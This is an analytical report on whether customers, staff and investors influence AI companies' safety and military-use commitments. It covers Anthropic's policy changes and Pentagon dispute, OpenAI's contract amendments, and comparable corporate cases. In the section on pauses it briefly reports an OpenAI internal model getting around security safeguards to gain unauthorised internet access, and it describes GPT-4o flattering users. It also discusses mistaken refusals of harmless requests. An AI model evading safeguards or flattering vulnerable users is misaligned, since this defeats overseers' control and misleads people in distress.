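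Anthropic dropped a safety commitment from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for published risk reports, which outside reviewers examine in some cases. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

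The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum. Anthropic announced it publicly, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it as a retreat. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Yet more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week. The new version may have put off some customers, but far too few to be noticeable among the signups caused by the Pentagon dispute.

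The other two companies also kept growing after their changes. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 200 million by August 2024. Google's Gemini app grew from roughly 350 million monthly users in March 2025 to 650 million in October. There seems to be no published estimate of how many customers either company lost. Growth this fast could hide a small boycott, but a reaction as large as Bud Light's would have been hard to miss.

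People who never read usage policies heard about the refusal because the Secretary of Defense set a public deadline and the president attacked the company by name. The refusal concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are much easier to picture than a rule that links safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI announced its deal within hours, so people had one company to leave and another to join. When Google dropped its pledge, the alternatives were less obvious, because OpenAI was already working with the weapons maker Anduril and Anthropic with Palantir.

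Consumers therefore provide the least protection to a promise that a company abandons before it is publicly disputed. A company that expects a government to object to a limit could remove it in a routine update and probably lose few customers. It would lose many more if it gave way during a public dispute.

Frequent revisions make it even harder for customers to keep track of commitments. Anthropic published four versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and May 2025. It published five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its changelog. Some of these updates may have strengthened the policy, but a customer would have to compare long documents to find out.

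### When customers want less caution

Customers notice some safety decisions immediately, especially those that take away something they like. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested online, and many described losing a companion or a trusted writing partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

The older model had a safety problem. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which can be dangerous for someone who is delusional or in distress. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do less of this. Some protesters wanted the old model's warmth, which was hard to separate from its flattery. Others had practical complaints, such as prompts that no longer worked as well, so the protest was only partly a demand for a less safe product.

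OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, two weeks before the Pentagon's deadline. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, although most users could not choose it because they did not pay. A fairly small group of users had kept the model available for another six months. These users could see for themselves whether the company had given them what they wanted, unlike people worried about weapons testing.

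Refusals cause a similar problem. A customer whose harmless request is refused is left without help and can easily try a competitor, but most customers never hear about it when a chatbot correctly refuses to help a terrorist. AI companies have responded to complaints about mistaken refusals, and Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models in 2024 partly as refusing fewer harmless requests. Reducing mistaken refusals is a real improvement, but a company cannot judge from complaints alone how far to reduce refusals.

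Biologists are the clearest current example of customers who notice a safety commitment and have reason to dislike it. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic's biology safeguards were strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that competitors sometimes used them as a selling point against Claude. He listed them among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially. Another was withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei was answering a critic and had reason to emphasise the sacrifices, but a laboratory that cannot get its questions answered has a good reason to buy from someone else.

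In November Anthropic disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which filter harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote of accepting "costly delays". Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers could still use the existing models.

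Anthropic does not seem to have published a figure for what the release pause cost. If a new model would have raised sales 5% above their third-quarter level, each month of delay would have cost about $276 million in revenue, nearly twice the annual value of the Pentagon's business. Customers also tend to switch when a competitor releases a stronger model, so the loss could outlast the pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

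Pausing hurts a company less if its competitors slow down too. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Lotz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

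Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may show confidence in the company's caution, but it may also reflect rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which could have made its unreleased models look more valuable. One morning's price is also weak evidence, especially for shares that had been trading for less than two weeks.

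The pause also shows that a company's written promises may be a poor guide to its later conduct. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, then paused anyway in November. Customers who left over the change because they expected the company not to pause would have been wrong, but Anthropic still had made no promise to pause the next time.

### Could audits, labels or published contracts help?

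Outside auditors can check things that customers cannot. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, and Accenture, and has given them "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators are much better placed than a subscriber to notice a skipped test or a misleading report. But Anthropic chose to give them this access and could presumably end it, unless a law required it. The arrangement is also only a few months old, and there is no sign yet that it has affected anyone's choice of chatbot.

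Labels have the best evidence, though it comes from other products. The coffee experiment shows that a simple mark from an outside certifier can raise sales of a product whose ethics shoppers cannot see. In Zou's survey, people who knew their assistant's training policy used, on average, 0.34 more of the five privacy tools than people who did not. That was twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is a correlation, and people who look up policies may simply be more careful. Still, it suggests that telling worried customers what companies do could work better than trying to worry them more.

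A safety label for AI would be hard to design. A certifier can inspect a coffee farm against a fixed standard, but AI models change every few months and experts disagree about which tests matter. A company could earn the label by passing the easiest tests. A single label for data protection, bioweapons and military contracts would also hide the differences between them, and a buyer may care about only one.

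Publishing government contracts would make it easier to check a company's commitments about how its models are used. Customers, or more realistically journalists, could see whether the company had accepted all lawful uses or kept specific limits. They could also see when the wording changed, so the company would find it harder to drop a promise quietly. But the government would have to agree to publication, some terms would stay secret, and the text could not show what happened on a classified network. Checking that would take an inspector with a security clearance and access to records of how the military used the model.

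The people who switched to Claude in February 2026 are the best evidence so far that information about a use commitment can change what people buy. They had no audit, label or full contract to go on, and relied on news reports and the fact that the government had punished the company. The punishment was fairly convincing evidence that the company meant to keep its promise, since it would be unlikely to accept punishment otherwise. A certifier could not reproduce such a punishment.

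Amodei puts more weight on staff than on customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and says those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Amodei wrote only that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". Recruits have reasons to flatter a new employer, but they are better placed than subscribers to judge safety work. A researcher can ask detailed questions before accepting a job, see much of the work after joining, and leave if it falls short of what the company promised.

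## Do companies follow their customers when a government pushes the other way?

Boycotts win concessions more often than their effect on sales would suggest. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examines US boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that were reported in at least one of five national newspapers. The sample covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about 25% won some concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the study leaves out those that none of the five newspapers reported.

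Boycotted companies' shares fell by an average of about 0.5% more than expected in the two days after the announcement. A steeper fall made a concession more likely, but that relationship nearly vanished once King accounted for newspaper coverage. Each earlier article about a boycott also added 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to the drop in the share price when a new article appeared.

The most admired companies lost less of their share value when a boycott began, but then received 4.4 times as much further media coverage as companies outside *Fortune*'s ranking. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) argued that boycotts threaten a company's resources mainly through the media, and found that they succeeded more often if the company's reputation and sales had already been falling.

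Companies can also respond without conceding. McDonnell and King, who studied 221 boycotts, describe companies publicising their good works, which dilutes the criticism without answering it. *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that by 2017 King thought companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many boycotts were competing for attention.

The most common grievances in the 1990–2005 sample were religious objections, racial discrimination and damage to the environment. A company could usually settle these by withdrawing an advertisement or changing how it hired, and no government would punish it for doing so. The 25% rate is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond when a government wants the opposite of what their customers want. There are too few of those cases to calculate a rate, but some are well documented.

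### Disney and Jimmy Kimmel

On 17 September 2025 Disney's ABC network suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over remarks about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Earlier that day Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, had said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC-affiliated stations, dropped the show. Nexstar needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger.

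Many viewers responded by cancelling Disney's streaming services. Antenna, which estimates streaming subscriptions, found that the share of subscribers who cancelled rose from 4% in August to 8% in September for Disney+, and from 5% to 10% for Hulu. Together the two services had about 4 million more cancellations than in an average month that summer, though people who cancelled both count twice. At $10 a month each, those subscriptions would be worth about $40 million a month, or 2% of Disney's streaming revenue.

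Disney announced on 22 September that Kimmel would return the next day. Its managers could see cancellations daily, so customers may well have influenced the decision. But hundreds of performers, whom Disney needs to make its programmes, had also signed an open letter defending Kimmel. The Republican senator Ted Cruz had compared Carr's words to a mafia threat, which made the government less likely to follow through on them. Carr had not issued any order, and revoking a broadcast licence would have meant years of litigation.

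A price rise that Disney announced on September 23 may also have caused some of that month's cancellations. Disney+ still ended the quarter with more subscribers worldwide than it started with.

Nexstar and Sinclair kept Kimmel's show off their stations until 26 September, longer than Disney did. This may be partly because they had no streaming subscribers to lose.

### Law firms and their clients

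In March and April 2025 President Trump signed orders against five large law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required agencies to make government contractors disclose any business with the firms. Like Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, the orders pressured the firms through their clients.

Paul Weiss settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work on causes it shared with the administration. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that some clients had said they wanted to stay with the firm but could not. Eight other firms also made deals. Perkins Coie went to court, where it said that its 15 largest clients all had government contracts or competed for them. These clients provided nearly a quarter of its revenue.

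Perkins Coie and the three other firms that sued had all won in the lower courts by the end of June. By then, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or giving more to those that had not. Some of the companies' lawyers doubted that a firm unwilling to defend itself would defend its clients. Microsoft moved one case from Simpson Thacher, which had made a deal, to Jenner & Block, which had sued.

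Clients can therefore push firms to fight or to settle. The most frightened clients acted within days. The reported support for firms that fought came later, after judges had begun to block the orders and made those firms less risky to hire. Eleven companies are also a small part of the market. Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, the two largest US firms by revenue, settled and remained very large.

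### Apple in California and Britain

Apple refused a government demand in 2016 without clear public support. A court had ordered it to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Chief executive Tim Cook argued in an open letter to customers that the same software could unlock other phones. Pew found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Even iPhone owners leaned slightly towards unlocking it.

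The government withdrew its case in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so Apple never learned how a long refusal would have affected its business. iPhone sales fell by 16% in the first three months of 2016, but Apple had already forecast lower revenue in January, before the court order, and sales of the iPhone 6 had set a record a year earlier. Public opinion at the time gave Apple little reason to refuse, though Cook may have expected customers to value strong security for years afterwards.

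In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. In February, Apple stopped offering new customers in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading a user's backups. It kept its promise never to build a backdoor and challenged the order before a tribunal.

British customers had little power over this outcome. The setting was off by default, so many probably never noticed its removal. Those who did could switch to another company, but the government could send that company a similar order.

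A second government had more influence. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* later reported a new order that covered only British users, so American pressure may have protected Americans.

### The losses expected after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that US intelligence was collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other American companies. The think tank ITIF predicted that US cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years as foreign customers left. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought the loss could reach $180 billion, or a quarter of the industry's revenue.

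These forecasts drew on what customers said soon after the news broke. In one industry survey that summer, 56% of respondents outside the United States said they were less likely to use an American cloud provider, but only 10% had cancelled a project.

Amazon's cloud revenue then grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without the disclosures, so this growth does not rule out a loss as large as ITIF predicted. A loss of a quarter of the industry's revenue would have been much easier to see. Some customers left, including the German government, which ended a contract with Verizon.

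The companies nevertheless changed their products. Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres, and Apple made encryption the default on iPhones in 2014. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court. Fear of losing customers probably contributed, as did the anger of engineers who learned that the NSA had tapped their systems. The companies could also make most of these changes without government permission, whereas a limit in a military contract needs the military's agreement.

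### How OpenAI changed its agreement

OpenAI announced its deal for classified military work on Friday 27 February 2026 and had new wording by the following Monday. In the first announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the deal contained the two limits that Anthropic had wanted, yet it also let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

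Both statements could be true, because the clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) mostly tied the limits to existing law.

| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | After the update of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable law |
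| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered by a ban on deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Unchanged |

The clause on purchased data closed an important gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the original wording would have left commercial records about Americans available to the Pentagon. US agencies can lawfully buy such records, and using AI to analyse huge amounts of them could amount to mass surveillance, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026).

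The Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic on the Friday to allow analysis of this kind of data, but on the Monday it accepted OpenAI's wording against it. The backlash may have persuaded officials to give way. They may also have thought that words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" left them enough room to do the analysis they wanted. For example, an analyst who searches purchased records for a foreign suspect and collects thousands of Americans' details could say that tracking Americans was not the aim. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* adds that the government does not count foreign intelligence programmes as domestic surveillance, even when they sweep up Americans' communications.

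OpenAI argues that its protection comes from its own controls as well as the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff can help check how the military uses them. If these controls work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of detecting a breach than Anthropic had. OpenAI also says that later changes in the law cannot loosen the limits, but the published clauses do not clearly say so, and they give a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

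Consumers were one of several groups objecting that weekend. The Decoder credits both cancellations and criticism from OpenAI's employees for the change. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. Altman explained the amendment in a message to staff, which he then shared publicly, and admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". WTOP's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported that he held an all-staff meeting the next day.

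ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3% on the Monday, so Altman was not reacting to a mass departure. As in King's boycotts, bad publicity and the fear of worse probably mattered more than sales already lost. The amendment also required little concession from either side, since OpenAI kept the contract and the Pentagon kept its "all lawful purposes" clause. An official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". Nobody has seen what OpenAI would do if its customers wanted something the Pentagon refused to accept.

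It is also unclear exactly what the two sides signed. They had not formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it, and neither side would release the contract that month, according to The Intercept (2026). A lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, which The Intercept described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They include OpenAI's agreement for classified work, but that document is dated 27 February, before the amendment, and the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains the limits it announced.

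The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that describes versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. According to the article, a government lawyer confirmed that this was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the phrase. If that account is true, OpenAI refused a Pentagon request before most customers knew about the issue. Otherwise, it agreed to weaken its safeguards, and customers didn't find out for seven months.

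### What the other suppliers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to supply models for classified work by the time Google did so in late April (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*) and gives the company no veto over how the military uses its models (Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026)). A Google spokesperson said the company believes AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*), but that statement does not bind the Pentagon.

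On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use". The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In that letter, written two months after the announcement, Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about limits in the contracts.

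The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents released for xAI and Google. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet released the companies' contracts for classified work.

Google's terms look at least as permissive as those that caused the backlash against OpenAI, but they do not seem to have hurt Gemini much. In June, consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini over ChatGPT. Google signed two months after the dispute peaked, and it did not appear to be replacing a punished competitor. By then, someone who objected to these terms had few well-known alternatives apart from Claude.

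### Why did Anthropic refuse?

The new customers may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep refusing when talks resumed in March, but they cannot have caused the original decision, because Amodei announced it before the rush to Claude began.

The founders' values are the simplest explanation, and the company's structure gives them unusual freedom to act on those values. Anthropic's prospectus describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company run by the seven founders. The share pays them nothing, so they would keep control even if a principled decision reduced profits. Anthropic planned to issue it just before the stock market listing, so it did not exist in February and matters more for any future refusal than for this one.

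The prospectus also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its board. Trustees who do not profit from a government contract should find it easier to turn one down. It is unclear what part they played in February.

Most of the Anthropic stock held by its strategic business partners carries no vote. This helps protect Anthropic if the government presses partners that also sell to the military, such as Amazon and Google, to abandon it, because they could not use these shares to vote for new management. They could still threaten to withhold chips, data centres or a place in their online stores.

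A company's control structure alone does not determine whether it resists government pressure. Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, but both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Founders' control lets leaders either keep or drop a promise that investors dislike. In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it removed its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

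Investors do not appear to have caused the refusal either. Some were uneasy about it, although the $30 billion investors had just supplied made it easier to afford. A stock market listing could give them more influence over any future refusal. Even shareholders with few votes can sell, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock.

### Staff had more power in 2018

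Employees have pushed at least one AI company to give up a military contract. In 2018 about 4,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the military, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and was wary of defence work for some time, according to Fortune (2026).

When news of Google's classified deal leaked in April 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, but the company went ahead. They made up about 0.3% of the staff at Google's parent company, compared with nearly 5% for those who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Google had also shown that employees could lose their jobs for protesting when it dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. The Maven contract was small, whereas refusing the 2026 deal might have shut Google out of a market that its main competitors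 had already entered.

Internal objections may still succeed against narrower projects. The Next Web reported that Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review. A supplier can refuse to build a particular weapon and still sell general access to its models, though it may not know what the military does with them on a classified network.

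During the dispute that week, almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter, according to Townhall, and Kahn describes OpenAI employees signing in support of Amodei's position. These employees had more leverage than most subscribers because they are harder to replace. The letter did not stop either company from signing a contract, but it may have contributed to OpenAI's amendment.

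Victories like the one over Maven can also be undone. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organisations behind them. Success was often partial or reversible, and depended partly on whether the organisation had a workable alternative. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a promise, because putting it into practice is a separate stage. The public still cannot see how OpenAI is handling that stage.

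### A contract written with boycotts in mind

A government can also use a contract to limit how much customers and staff can influence a company. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. A lawyer for Israel's finance ministry said at the time that the terms barred the companies from shutting down services in response to boycott pressure. In 2025 the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported, based on leaked documents, that the companies also could not suspend service even if the government broke their usual terms of use.

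If the reports are accurate, a company that gave in to a boycott would have to break its government contract. If it expected to lose $100 million from the boycott but pay $300 million in damages for breaking the contract, it would keep serving the government even if every customer who threatened to leave did so. Customers would have to act before the company signs, when few of them know a contract is coming.

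By contrast, Microsoft, which had lost the bidding for Nimbus, cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said this kind of mass surveillance broke its terms of service. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, but the company acted after its own review supported some of the *Guardian*'s evidence. According to the *Guardian*, the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

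### When other companies fill the gap

A company's refusal can keep its technology out of a project without stopping the project. After Google left Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. By 2026 the Maven system that Palantir supplied was running on Claude, so Google's refusal had eventually created business for Anthropic, a company with a stronger reputation for caution.

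Stopping a use altogether would require every capable supplier to refuse. If eight companies decided independently and each was 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all eight would refuse is 43%. In practice, one company's refusal gives the others a reason to accept, because the contract becomes easier to win.

A refusal is more effective if the supplier is hard to replace. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March, during the phase-out, that US Central Command was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic therefore had some bargaining power for a time, though its refusal did not immediately stop the military from using its model. The May agreements, which DW notes left Anthropic out, weakened its position by giving the Pentagon eight other suppliers.

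A company's refusal may still change the terms its competitors get. Without Anthropic's public objection to purchased data, far fewer people would have known to check OpenAI's contract for it, and Altman might never have asked the Pentagon for the extra clause. OpenAI also says it asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon had done so, one refusal and a weekend of protest could have produced a modest limit across the industry, but there is no sign of this in Google's reported terms.
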